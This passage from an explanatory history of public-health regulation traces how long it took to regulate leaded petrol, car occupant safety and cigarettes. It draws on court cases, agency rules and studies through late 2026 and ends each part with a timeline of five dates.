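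According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, Japan was the first country to regulate the additive and Germany was the first in Europe. Germany capped lead at 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 grams in 1976. A 1978 European directive set a ceiling of 0.4 grams, but it also barred member states from setting a limit below 0.15 grams, so none could require unleaded petrol.

Britain began pressing for a change in 1983, after a well-funded public campaign and shortly before a general election. The European Commission at first reacted negatively. Then Germany, worried about its dying forests, decided that its cars needed catalytic converters and backed Britain. A 1985 directive required every member state to have unleaded petrol on sale by October 1989. Nigel Haigh, who wrote a panel on these events for Needleman and Gee's chapter, thinks that the two concerns coincided by pure chance, and that the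 directive might have failed or come later without either of them.

The European Union banned most leaded petrol in 2000. Iraq and Jordan were still using it around 2005. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

### Children's blood

The lead in American petrol fell by about half between 1976 and 1980, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. *Lead in petrol* (1990), an article in a World Health Organization journal, notes that the two declined closely together in national surveys. Needleman and Gee report that children's average blood lead was 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976, 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. Kovarik gives a higher starting average of 16.5 for children under six. The share of young children at or above 10 micrograms fell from 77.8% in the late 1970s to 4.4% in the early 1990s.

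Petrol does not account for all of this, because manufacturers also removed lead from food-can solder and house paint during these years. But few health rules have had such a large and measurable effect. One estimate is that the overall decline in blood lead raised the population's average IQ by five to six points. Lead from old exhaust still remains in city soil.

### Aviation fuel in 2026

Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded petrol. Their fuel is the only transport fuel in the United States that contains lead, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). These aircraft used about 180 million gallons in 2023. They have no catalytic converters, so their owners never had the reason carmakers had to want unleaded fuel.

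In 2023 the EPA formally found that lead from aircraft fuel may endanger public health, which obliges the FAA to write a fuel standard. The FAA has not started the rulemaking. It wants to compare three unleaded fuels first and expects to finish in spring 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*). Even a proposed rule is therefore likely to come at least three years after the finding.

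Congress has set a goal of eliminating leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, with two more years for Alaska. Meanwhile, federal law limits airports' freedom to stop selling it, to protect pilots whose engines cannot yet use anything else. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, complained that the FAA's draft plan treated 2030 as an aspiration, and the final version still calls it a goal. The pilots' association AOPA reports that a departing FAA official has suggested the date could slip. California's own ban takes effect in 2031.

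Offering unleaded fuel has not been enough to end sales of leaded aviation fuel. *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* (Walsh, 2026) describes an airport that sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years although it also stocked an unleaded one. None of the three developers of unleaded fuel supports mixing its product with a rival's, so a pilot who switches may have trouble refuelling at other airports.

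### The five dates

| Date | Leaded petrol in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| First warning | 1922, Clark's letter to the Public Health Service |
| Strong evidence | 1979, Needleman's study of children's teeth |
| First binding rule | 1924, short-lived local sales bans; 1973, the first national limit |
| Controlling rule | 1973, the EPA's phase-down, tightened in 1985 |
| Full effect | 1986, when the lowest limit applied; aviation fuel remains outside it |

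The national limit came 51 years after the first warning, and the ban for road vehicles 74 years after. The EPA wrote its rule six years before Needleman's study provided strong evidence, so the lag measured from that evidence is negative. A stricter court could have made the agency wait for the study. Much of the delay before 1973 came from a lack of independent research, which the 1926 committee had asked the government to fund.

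## Car safety, from the first crash research to mandatory airbags

Asbestos and lead harmed people slowly, so researchers had to prove the harm before anyone would regulate it. Car crashes kill people in plain view, and American officials were counting the deaths long before they regulated cars. By 1929 motor vehicles were the leading cause of accidental death in the United States, according to the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). The country had no national safety standards for cars until 1967.

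### Blaming the driver

Most people blamed the deaths on bad driving, and governments responded with driver education, traffic police and better roads. They were largely right about why cars crash. In a 2008 study for Congress, investigators attributed about 95% of crashes to driver error or road conditions, and 2.4% to vehicle failure. But the cause of a crash and the cause of an injury can differ. A careless driver who hits a tree may die because the steering column strikes his chest, and a carmaker can redesign the column.

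The falling death rate also seemed to show that the existing approach worked. The United States had about 24 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921 and about 5 in 1960. Total deaths stayed high because people drove far more.

### DeHaven and the Cornell programme

Hugh DeHaven survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot in the First World War and suspected that his belt buckle had caused his internal injuries. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that the body could briefly withstand about 200 times the force of gravity if the force was spread widely enough and the surface gave way a little. Survival therefore depended partly on what a person hit, which engineers could change.

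DeHaven started a project at Cornell University's medical college to study injuries in aircraft crashes. In the early 1950s Cornell began a similar programme on cars, in which police and doctors reported how people in crashes had been hurt and which part of the car had hurt them. The researchers found that people thrown out of the car were about five times as likely to die as those who stayed inside, although many drivers believed it was safer to be thrown clear. They also identified steering assemblies and dashboards as major causes of injury.

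Ford used some of this work in its 1956 models, which had stronger door latches and a recessed steering wheel, with seat belts as an option. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many in the industry concluded that safety did not sell. The sales were weak evidence for this, since buyers choose a car for many reasons, but the conclusion gave carmakers little incentive to go further. Some states acted before the federal government. Wisconsin, for example, passed a law in 1961 that required front seat belts in new cars.

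### The act of 1966

Road deaths rose from about 36,000 in 1961 to about 51,000 in 1966, and deaths per mile driven rose too. In July 1965 a Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff questioned the heads of General Motors (GM). The company had made $1.7 billion the year before and spent about $1.25 million on safety research.

In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He argued that carmakers knew how to protect people in crashes but chose to spend money on styling instead. The best-known chapter attacked the handling of GM's Chevrolet Corvair. A government study in 1972 found that the Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars, but Nader had based his broader case about car interiors on the crash-injury research.

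GM hired private detectives, who followed Nader and asked acquaintances about his private life. The press found out, and on 22 March 1966 GM's president apologised to the subcommittee on live television. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September, less than six months later. It is hard to say how much the scandal contributed, because the hearings had started before it and road deaths were rising anyway, but it made defending the industry awkward for any legislator.

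Congress passed the act unanimously, according to Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017). Congress told the new agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to write safety standards for all new vehicles and to treat cost as secondary. The standards had to be "practicable" and "objective", and carmakers later relied on both requirements in court. The agency issued its first standards in 1967, mostly by adopting existing ones, as Congress had instructed.

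### Airbags, 1969 to 1998

One of the first standards, number 208, required seat belts in all new cars. Most people did not wear them, so in 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed "passive restraints", which protect people without their having to do anything. One was the airbag, which inflates when a sensor detects a sudden loss of speed. The other was the automatic seat belt, which was attached to the door and closed around the occupant.

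The department adopted a passive-restraint requirement in 1970. In 1972 it decided that cars built after 15 August 1975 would have to provide full passive protection for everyone in the front seats. Until then, carmakers could instead fit ordinary belts with an ignition interlock, which stopped the car from starting until people buckled up. Mashaw and Harfst report that Ford's Lee Iacocca championed the interlock, and that the department included it after Ford officials met President Nixon.

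Chrysler and other carmakers sued. In December 1972 a federal appeals court held that the department could require passive restraints, but that its crash test was not objective enough. The Supreme Court later described this as a ruling for the department, while Mashaw and Harfst count it among the agency's defeats. Both are fair, because the department kept its authority but could not enforce the requirement until it had a better test. The ruling left the interlock in place, so most carmakers put interlocks in their 1974 models.

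Drivers hated seat-belt interlocks. Safety advocates estimated that the devices might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned them in 1974, along with any warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The limit on buzzers lasted until 2012. Congress also gave itself a veto over future passive-restraint rules.

In 1975 the department postponed the passive-restraint deadline by a year. In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman found the devices feasible but suspended the requirement, because he expected the public to resist them as it had resisted the interlock. He proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial within months and issued a new requirement in 1977, covering large cars from model year 1982 and all cars by model year 1984. The agency estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. An appeals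 court upheld the requirement in 1979, and Congress did not use its veto.

The Reagan administration took office in January 1981, when the car industry was in trouble. The next month the new secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the rule. In April he delayed it by a year, and in October the agency revoked it. The agency had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and owners could unhook most of these belts and leave them unhooked. The agency said it could no longer count on enough benefit to justify a cost of about $1 billion.

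The insurer State Farm challenged the decision. Insurers had the money to sue and a reason to, since they pay for many of the injuries that airbags prevent. On 24 June 1983 all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that the revocation was arbitrary, because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Five of them also found that it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. People have to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt keeps working until somebody unhooks it, so habit would favour its use.

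The court sent the question back to the agency rather than ordering airbags or reinstating the 1977 rule. By then the agency had issued about 60 notices on the subject. The decision still requires agencies to justify repealing a rule by the same standard as making one, so court review can slow deregulation as well as regulation.

In July 1984 Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued another rule, requiring passive restraints in 10% of new cars from September 1986 and in all of them from September 1989, unless states with two-thirds of the population passed strong enough seat-belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers spent heavily on lobbying for seat-belt laws. Many states passed them, but too few met the federal criteria, so the rule took effect. Carmakers could still choose automatic belts instead of airbags. In December 1991 Congress ordered front airbags in all new cars from 1 September 1997 and in all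 new light trucks a year later.

Airbags reached every new car and light truck 29 years after the first proposal. Some of the caution was justified. NHTSA later estimated that airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children and small adults, and most of them in vehicles built before 1998. Airbags have saved far more people than that, but more testing of the kind Coleman proposed might have revealed the problem sooner.

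### Laws that make people buckle up

The Australian state of Victoria made wearing seat belts compulsory in December 1970, before any car company had put an airbag on general sale. In July 1984, New York became the first American state to require adults to wear them. Only about one American driver in seven wore a belt at that time.

A belt law can work much faster than a standard for new cars because it needs no new technology and applies to every car that already has belts. Mashaw and Harfst note that a vehicle standard takes six to eight years to produce significant benefits, and that old cars take decades to disappear. By the agency's estimate, belts saved 14,570 lives in 2002 and airbags saved 2,473. Older cars without airbags account for part of the difference, but belts would probably have saved far more people in the 1970s than airbags could have.

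Belt laws were harder to pass than vehicle standards because they restrict drivers, who vote, rather than manufacturers. Congress had seen the reaction to the seat-belt interlock. In 2022 about 92% of people in front seats wore belts, but Motor1's *Buckle Up* reports that New Hampshire still has no belt law for adults and that 18 states do not require adults in the back seat to wear one.

### From rules to recalls

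A recall requires a manufacturer to fix a defect in cars it has already sold. Congress gave the agency power over recalls in 1966 almost as an afterthought, because defects cause so few crashes. By the mid-1980s, Mashaw and Harfst argue, the agency had largely stopped writing important rules and relied on recalls instead. It oversaw the recall of about 15 million vehicles from 1966 to 1970 and more than 39 million from 1976 to 1980.

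Their main explanation is that courts made it hard to issue rules and easy to order recalls. Manufacturers could challenge a standard before anyone had tried to comply with it, and judges demanded real-world evidence that the required technology would work. Such evidence could not exist for a device that nobody had sold yet. The agency lost six of its ten rulemaking cases between 1968 and 1978, including one on antilock brakes. In recall cases it had to show only that more than a trivial number of safety parts had failed, without explaining the failures or proving that they had injured anyone.

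Congress and the White House pushed in the same direction. The 1974 law that banned the interlock also required free repairs in recalls and doubled the fines. From the mid-1970s the White House demanded increasingly strict cost-benefit analysis of new standards, but not of recalls. Within the agency, lawyers and economists gained influence over engineers, and the enthusiastic head of the rulemaking office was posted to a research centre in rural Ohio.

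Rulemaking recovered after about 2000, largely because Congress ordered specific rules. Mashaw and Harfst find that most of the new rules required equipment that carmakers were already installing or that other countries already required. This made the rules easy to defend but limited what they achieved. Earlier standards showed some of the same pattern. NHTSA identified 18 life-saving technologies in cars linked to its standards up to 2002, and manufacturers had introduced all of them before the standard. Fourteen were already in at least half of new cars when the requirement took effect, although this is unsurprising for the nine that belonged to the first set of standards.

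The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed this history before a Senate subcommittee in 2013. He said that the agency had continued to issue many rules, that recalls had not increased after its defeats in court, and that judges had not struck down its rules unusually often. He accepted that final rule documents fell from 49 a year in 1967–76 to 19 a year in 1977–86. Mashaw and Harfst reply that such counts give a minor amendment the same weight as an airbag requirement. Their approach seems more useful for measuring a lag, which depends on when a rule put protection into cars that would otherwise have lacked it. But their explanation is harder to test than their description, because courts, presidents and Congress all turned against new standards at around the same time. Other scholars have cited the case as evidence that US rulemaking in general has become slow and rare, a claim known as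 ossification.

### Late rules, up to December 2026

Agencies often miss the deadlines Congress gives them. NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024) lists 57 rulemakings that Congress had ordered, of which the agency had completed 38 by December 2024. Four of the 21 orders in a 2012 transport act were still unfinished.

One of these four was a rule on rear seat belt reminders, which two advocacy groups had petitioned for in 2007. The Center for Auto Safety (2019) complained that only 13% of new vehicles had rear reminders, 17 years after the agency began encouraging manufacturers to install them. The agency issued the rule in January 2025. By then Europe had required reminders in all new cars for more than three years.

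NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025) estimates that rear seat belt reminders will prevent 26 to 39 deaths a year, with benefits well above the cost of about $20 for each car that lacks them. Manufacturers asked for more time, saying they normally need 24 to 36 months to test new software on one model, while the rule gave them about 15 months to do this for all their models. In April 2026 NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) moved the deadlines to September 2028. The agency acknowledged that it could not quantify the costs and benefits of the delay. Because it used an interim final rule, the delay went through much faster than the original rule had.

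Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, that they would put it in nearly all their vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have done so, including on heavier pickups and vans. They did this voluntarily, years before any rule will require it, but the standard they agreed to was low. A car could meet it by slowing by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph.

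Congress ordered a binding rule in its 2021 infrastructure law and left the timing to the department. The rule, published in May 2024, is much stricter than the promise. It requires cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in the dark. The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged it in court. In a press release on 24 November 2026, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA announced a proposal to postpone the deadline. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final rule.

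| | Rear seat-belt reminders | Automatic emergency braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congress ordered the rule | 2012 | 2021 |
| Deadline for issuing it | 2015 | None |
| Final rule | January 2025 | May 2024 |
| Original compliance date | September 2027 | September 2029 |
| Compliance date in December 2026 | September 2028 | September 2029; 2031 proposed |

The agency wants more time because model year 2025 cars still struggled to avoid collisions at high speed and in low light. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and pointed out that the department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. Both sides may be right about the technology, since some manufacturers could be much closer to meeting the standard than others.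 The case also fits Mashaw and Harfst's argument, since the rule demands more than most carmakers currently sell and has run into a lawsuit and a proposed delay.

A 2025 executive order is another obstacle to new standards. It requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington. In June 2026, NHTSA published 14 rules that removed obsolete text from its standards.

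### The five dates and the death rate

| Date | Protection of car occupants in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| First warning | 1942, DeHaven's study of falls; the deaths themselves were obvious much earlier |
| Strong evidence | 1950s, the Cornell findings on ejection and car interiors |
| First binding rule | 1961, Wisconsin's seat-belt requirement; 1967, the first national standards |
| Controlling rule | 1984, the first state law on wearing belts and the federal rule on passive restraints |
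| Full effect | 1998 for airbags in new vehicles; not reached for belt use |

The national standards came 25 years after DeHaven's study and just over a decade after the main Cornell findings. Choosing 1984 as the controlling date is debatable, because no single rule removed most of the danger.

The US road death rate fell from 5.5 per 100 million miles in 1966 to about 1.2 in 2024. Regulation accounts for only part of that improvement. In a 2004 study that Mashaw and Harfst discuss, NHTSA estimated that the rate for people inside cars and light trucks fell from 4.61 in 1960 to 1.25 in 2002, and that it would have fallen to 2.18 without any of the safety technologies introduced since 1960 and with nobody wearing belts. By that estimate, the technologies and belts account for just over a quarter of the fall, but they prevented more than 40% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred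 in 2002. Not all of that effect was due to regulation, because carmakers would have installed some of the equipment without a rule.

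## Cigarettes, from the studies of 1950 to product regulation

Lung cancer, unlike a crash injury, develops over decades. When lung cancer deaths began to rise early in the twentieth century, many doctors attributed the increase to better diagnosis. Others blamed car exhaust.

A few researchers suspected tobacco before 1950. Isaac Adler's 1912 monograph on lung cancer listed tobacco and alcohol as possible causes, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*. Two German studies, in 1939 and 1943, compared the smoking habits of lung cancer patients and people without cancer, and most of the patients smoked cigarettes. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* notes that English-speaking researchers rarely cited this work until much later, partly because of the war.

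### The studies of 1950

Two case-control studies published in 1950 changed the debate. A case-control study compares the past habits of people who have a disease (the cases) with those of similar people who do not (the controls).

In the United States, Ernst Wynder, a medical student, worked with Evarts Graham, a prominent chest surgeon who smoked heavily. In Britain, Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill sent interviewers to 20 London hospitals. They matched each lung cancer patient with another patient of the same sex and age group, usually in the same hospital. Doll did not expect smoking to be the cause, and *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors* reports that he and Hill suspected tarmac or car fumes.

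| Men only | Wynder and Graham | Doll and Hill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lung cancer patients | 605 | 649 |
| Comparison patients | 780 | 649 |
| Non-smokers among the cancer patients | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Non-smokers among the comparison patients | 14.6% | 4.2% |
| Heaviest smokers among the cancer patients | 51.2% | 26.0% |
| Heaviest smokers among the comparison patients | 19.1% | 13.5% |

The rows for heavy smokers are not comparable between the studies because each pair of researchers defined heavy smoking differently. The usual summary of such data is the odds ratio, which divides the odds of being a smoker among the cases by the odds among the controls. For Doll and Hill's men it is about 14, but that figure is imprecise because only two of their 649 male cancer patients had never smoked.

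The small number of non-smokers also helps to explain why nobody had noticed the link sooner. In 1950, 80% of British men smoked (Kinlen, 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*), so a doctor would have seen nothing unusual in a lung cancer patient who smoked.

### Doubts and answers

Critics objected that patients who knew they had lung cancer might exaggerate their smoking, or that interviewers might press them harder. Doll and Hill could test this because some of their patients had been wrongly diagnosed with lung cancer. These patients had smoked about as much as the controls.

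Another objection was that comparing hospital patients might mislead, because they are an unusual group. Doll and Hill therefore began a cohort study, which records people's habits first and then tracks who falls ill. In 1951 they asked British doctors how much they smoked. By 1954, 36 of the men aged 35 or over had died of lung cancer, all of whom had smoked. The yearly death rate from the disease was zero among non-smokers, about 0.5 per thousand among light smokers and 1.1 per thousand among the heaviest. *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) reports on 34,439 of the male doctors, who were followed until 2001. Califf (2026) recalls in *Smoke and Mirrors* that the doctors who smoked died about ten years earlier than those who did not.

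The hardest objection to answer came from Ronald Fisher, a statistician and paid consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers. He suggested that some inherited trait might both make people want to smoke and make them prone to cancer. A cohort study cannot rule this out, because it does not assign people at random to smoke or not.

Jerome Cornfield, an American government statistician, and five colleagues answered him in 1959. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *r*. If a share *p* of smokers and a smaller share *q* of non-smokers have the trait, smokers will get lung cancer more often than non-smokers by a factor of

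(1 + *p*(*r* − 1)) / (1 + *q*(*r* − 1)).

However large *r* is, this can never exceed *p*/*q*. To explain a tenfold difference in risk, the trait would have to be at least ten times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 9% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would have to have it. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes the conclusion that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

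This turns the vague possibility of a hidden trait into a claim that needs strong evidence, which Fisher's side never provided. It still doesn't prove that smoking causes cancer, and the argument works only because the effect is so large. A hidden trait could much more easily explain a 20% higher risk.

### The campaign of 1954

In December 1953, Wynder, Graham and a colleague reported that tar from cigarette smoke caused cancer when they painted it on the skin of mice. The heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York that month and hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it they said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, and promised to pay for research into the question.

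The companies then set up a research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, under a respected geneticist, Clarence Cook Little. Much of its money went to sound research on the biology of cancer that had little to do with smoking. The companies could then say that they were looking for the answer, that serious scientists were still working on it, and that any law should wait for the results. A 1969 memo at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson described the aim with the words "Doubt is our product". The grants also gave the companies contacts with scientists who could testify for them.

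Unlike the makers of leaded petrol, the tobacco companies faced strong independent evidence from the start and needed only to make it look disputed. The effect of their campaign is hard to measure, because nicotine addiction and heavy advertising also encouraged smoking. But cigarette consumption per American adult, after falling in 1953 and 1954, rose again and peaked in 1963.

### The report of 1964 and the law of 1965

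The Surgeon General appointed a committee of ten experts in 1962 and let the tobacco industry object to any nominee. None of the ten had taken a public position on smoking. Their report of January 1964 concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

*Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes how the committee reached its conclusion. Across 25 case-control studies, the combined odds ratio was 5.43, and all but two of the studies showed a statistically significant link between smoking and lung cancer. In seven cohort studies, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. The committee dismissed two studies by the American Tobacco Company, which had found no extra deaths in its workforce of heavy smokers. The company had compared its workers with the general public, which includes people too ill to work, and did not know which of its workers smoked.

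The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, responded within months. In June 1964 it issued a rule that would have required packs and advertisements to warn that smoking could cause death from cancer. In 1965 Congress replaced the rule with a law that required a weaker warning, on packs only: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health".

The law also barred anyone from requiring any other health statement on a cigarette pack. States could not demand stronger warnings, and for several years the commission could not require any warning in advertisements. Companies that had opposed the commission's rule therefore had to print only one mild sentence on their packs and were protected from 50 different state laws.

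Congress strengthened the warning on cigarette packs in a 1969 act and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971. Broadcasters had been giving free airtime to anti-smoking messages since 1967, because federal regulators required stations that ran cigarette advertisements to air the other side. Most of these messages went off the air after the advertising ended.

The 1969 act also barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. More than 30 years later, in 2001, the Supreme Court relied on that provision to strike down a Massachusetts rule against outdoor cigarette advertising near schools.

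### What lawsuits achieved before the statute

Smokers began suing in 1954, and by the mid-1990s none had collected any damages. The companies argued that the science was unsettled and that smokers knew the risk because the packs carried a warning. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the 1969 act blocked claims that companies' advertising after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, but that smokers could still sue for fraud.

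The states had a better case because they sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers, so the companies could not reply that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. Mississippi sued first, in 1994. Four states settled separately, and the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998. The companies promised about $206 billion over 25 years, stopped advertising with billboards and cartoon characters, and closed the Council for Tobacco Research. They also raised prices sharply to cover the cost, which probably did more to reduce smoking than the advertising limits. The lawsuits made millions of pages of internal documents public, including the 1969 memo.

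The agreement did not regulate the cigarettes themselves, and states could spend the money on anything. Most spent little of it on preventing smoking.

Meanwhile the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had tried to act without a new statute. In 1996 it declared that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it, and it restricted sales and advertising to young people. The companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. The majority called smoking "perhaps the single most significant threat to public health" in the country. But it reasoned that the drug laws would require the FDA to ban a device so unsafe, while Congress had passed several laws since 1965 that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale. Congress took nine more years to give the FDA the explicit permission it needed.

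### The act of 2009 and the warnings still missing

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA power over the manufacture, marketing and sale of tobacco. According to ACS CAN (2016), the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm, American tobacco had until then been largely unregulated apart from warning labels and some limits on advertising. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the act, while several rivals challenged it in court. The FDA may not ban cigarettes outright, but before selling a tobacco product introduced after 15 February 2007, a company generally has to show that the sale is appropriate for public health.

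Congress also ordered new warnings with colour pictures on the top half of both sides of each pack, but they have still not appeared. Two federal appeals court opinions in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* explain why (Smith, 2024; Willett, 2026).

- **2011–12:** The FDA issued a rule with nine pictures. An appeals court in Washington struck it down under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because the agency had no evidence that the pictures would reduce smoking.
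- **2019–20:** After health groups sued over the delay, the FDA proposed and issued a second rule. It now gave its aim as public understanding of the risks, and it had tested the warnings on consumers. Companies sued within a month.
- **2022–24:** A Texas judge struck down this rule under the First Amendment, and the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision.
- **2025:** The Texas judge postponed the rule on other grounds, and a judge in Georgia threw it out because the FDA had not disclosed some of its data during the comment period.
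- **August 2026:** The Fifth Circuit upheld the postponement. Congress had listed nine warnings, and the FDA's rule had eleven.

The FDA had rewritten most of the warning texts partly because a 2014 Surgeon General's report had linked smoking to more diseases. Using the statute's exact words would have avoided the latest defeat but left out the newer science. An appeal of the Georgia decision was pending in August 2026. Until a rule survives in court, companies must use the four warnings Congress wrote in 1984. Smith notes that these typically cover about 5% of the pack.

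### Menthol

The 2009 act banned sweet and fruit flavours in cigarettes but exempted menthol, which cools the throat and makes smoke less harsh. Menthol cigarettes make up more than a third of cigarettes sold in the United States, and about 80% of Black smokers use them. The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) describes what happened after the FDA proposed a menthol ban in 2022.

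The FDA received about 175,000 comments in three months. Researchers at Rutgers University found that 97% were form letters against the ban, and nearly half of those used wording from campaigns by the companies Altria or Reynolds American. The agency missed its deadlines in August 2023 and March 2024. In April 2024 the Biden administration postponed the ban indefinitely, citing the "immense amount of feedback", and the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025.

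The letters may not have been decisive, because the number of comments is not supposed to matter and President Biden needed Black voters in the 2024 election. Some civil rights and police groups, several with tobacco funding, warned that a ban would lead to illegal sales and biased policing. The concern was serious, but The Examination reports that researchers found no such outcome after Canada and the European Union imposed bans. By one estimate, an American ban would prevent 650,000 early deaths over 40 years.

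### Britain and the world treaty

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, concluded in 1962 that smoking caused lung cancer, two years before the Surgeon General's committee did. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, more than five years before the United States. Ministers relied on voluntary agreements with the companies for many other measures, including pack warnings from 1971.

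England banned smoking in enclosed workplaces and public places in July 2007, after the other parts of the United Kingdom. The ban came 45 years after the college's report, but it was mainly a response to the harm smoke does to bystanders. The first strong evidence of that harm came in 1981, 26 years before the ban, when a Japanese study found more lung cancer among non-smoking women whose husbands smoked.

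Governments adopted the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003, and it came into force in February 2005. Countries that join must require warnings on at least 30% of the main faces of a pack and, where their constitutions allow, ban tobacco advertising. The United States signed in 2004 but never ratified the treaty.

The latest British law goes further. In October 2023 the government announced that it would raise the legal age for buying tobacco every year. An election interrupted the first bill, and a second became law in April 2026 (Partridge, 2026, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*). Nixon (2026), in *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act*, counts almost a thousand days from announcement to law. Nixon is an executive at Philip Morris International, but the count is consistent with the dates.

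From 1 January 2027 no shop may sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024), a page updated in November 2026. The oldest of these people turn 18 on that day, so the law takes away no one's existing right to buy. Because it exempts everyone born earlier, the ban will not cover all adults until late this century. New Zealand passed a similar law in 2022 and repealed it in 2024, before the sales ban began.

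### E-cigarettes

An e-cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour. The Washington Examiner's *Timeline of electronic cigarettes milestones* dates the first American sales to late 2006. In 2009 the FDA told customs officials to stop imports because it considered e-cigarettes unapproved drug devices. It lost in court in 2010, and the judges directed it to use its new tobacco powers instead.

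Those powers covered only cigarettes and three other kinds of tobacco until the FDA extended them by rule. The agency proposed the rule in April 2014 and published it in May 2016 as *Deeming Tobacco Products To Be Subject to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2016). It took effect on 8 August 2016, nearly ten years after the product arrived and about five and a half years after the court had told the agency which powers to use.

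Even then the FDA let companies keep selling existing products while they applied for approval. In 2017 it extended the application deadline for e-cigarettes to 2022. Health groups sued, and in 2019 a court struck down the extension and later set a deadline of September 2020. The share of American high school students who vaped rose from about 12% in 2017 to 27% in 2019, and the FDA's commissioner called it an epidemic-level rise. A two-year delay mattered far more than it would have for asbestos, because a new product could spread through schools that quickly.

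The case for waiting was also stronger than it had been for cigarettes. Vaping is less harmful than smoking and helps some adults quit, and nobody yet knows its long-term effects. The act's cut-off date worked against the safer product, since cigarettes already on sale in 2007 could stay without this review while nearly every e-cigarette needed it. *The FDA's new e-cigarette rule* (2016), an article from the law firm Dinsmore, argued that the rule might do more harm than good.

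Regulation was still unsettled in late 2026. The FDA has refused applications for millions of flavoured products, but PBS's *FDA move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches into U.S. blindsides officials* describes shops full of illegal ones. In May the FDA (2026) said it would not prioritise enforcement against many unapproved e-cigarettes whose applications had passed an initial check. Health groups sued in July, arguing that the policy repeats the mistake of 2017, again without public comment (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026).

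The FDA has also had trouble being strict. Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection* reports an August 2026 ruling that the agency's repeated refusals of flavoured products amounted to a rule and so also needed public comment. In September the FDA (2026) announced that it was reconsidering its whole system for reviewing products before sale.

### The five dates

| Date | United States | Britain |
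| --- | --- | --- |
| First warning | 1939, the first German case-control study; Adler had raised the possibility in 1912 | The same |
| Strong evidence | 1950, Wynder and Graham | 1950, Doll and Hill |
| First binding rule | 1965, the labelling act | 1965, the ban on television advertising |
| Controlling rule | 2009, the Tobacco Control Act | 2007, the smoke-free law in England |
| Full effect | Not reached by December 2026 | Not reached; the rising age limit starts in 2027 |

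Britain and the United States each adopted their first rule aimed at the disease 15 years after there was strong evidence, although Britain had banned sales to children under 16 since 1908. The American statute regulating the product came 59 years after the evidence.

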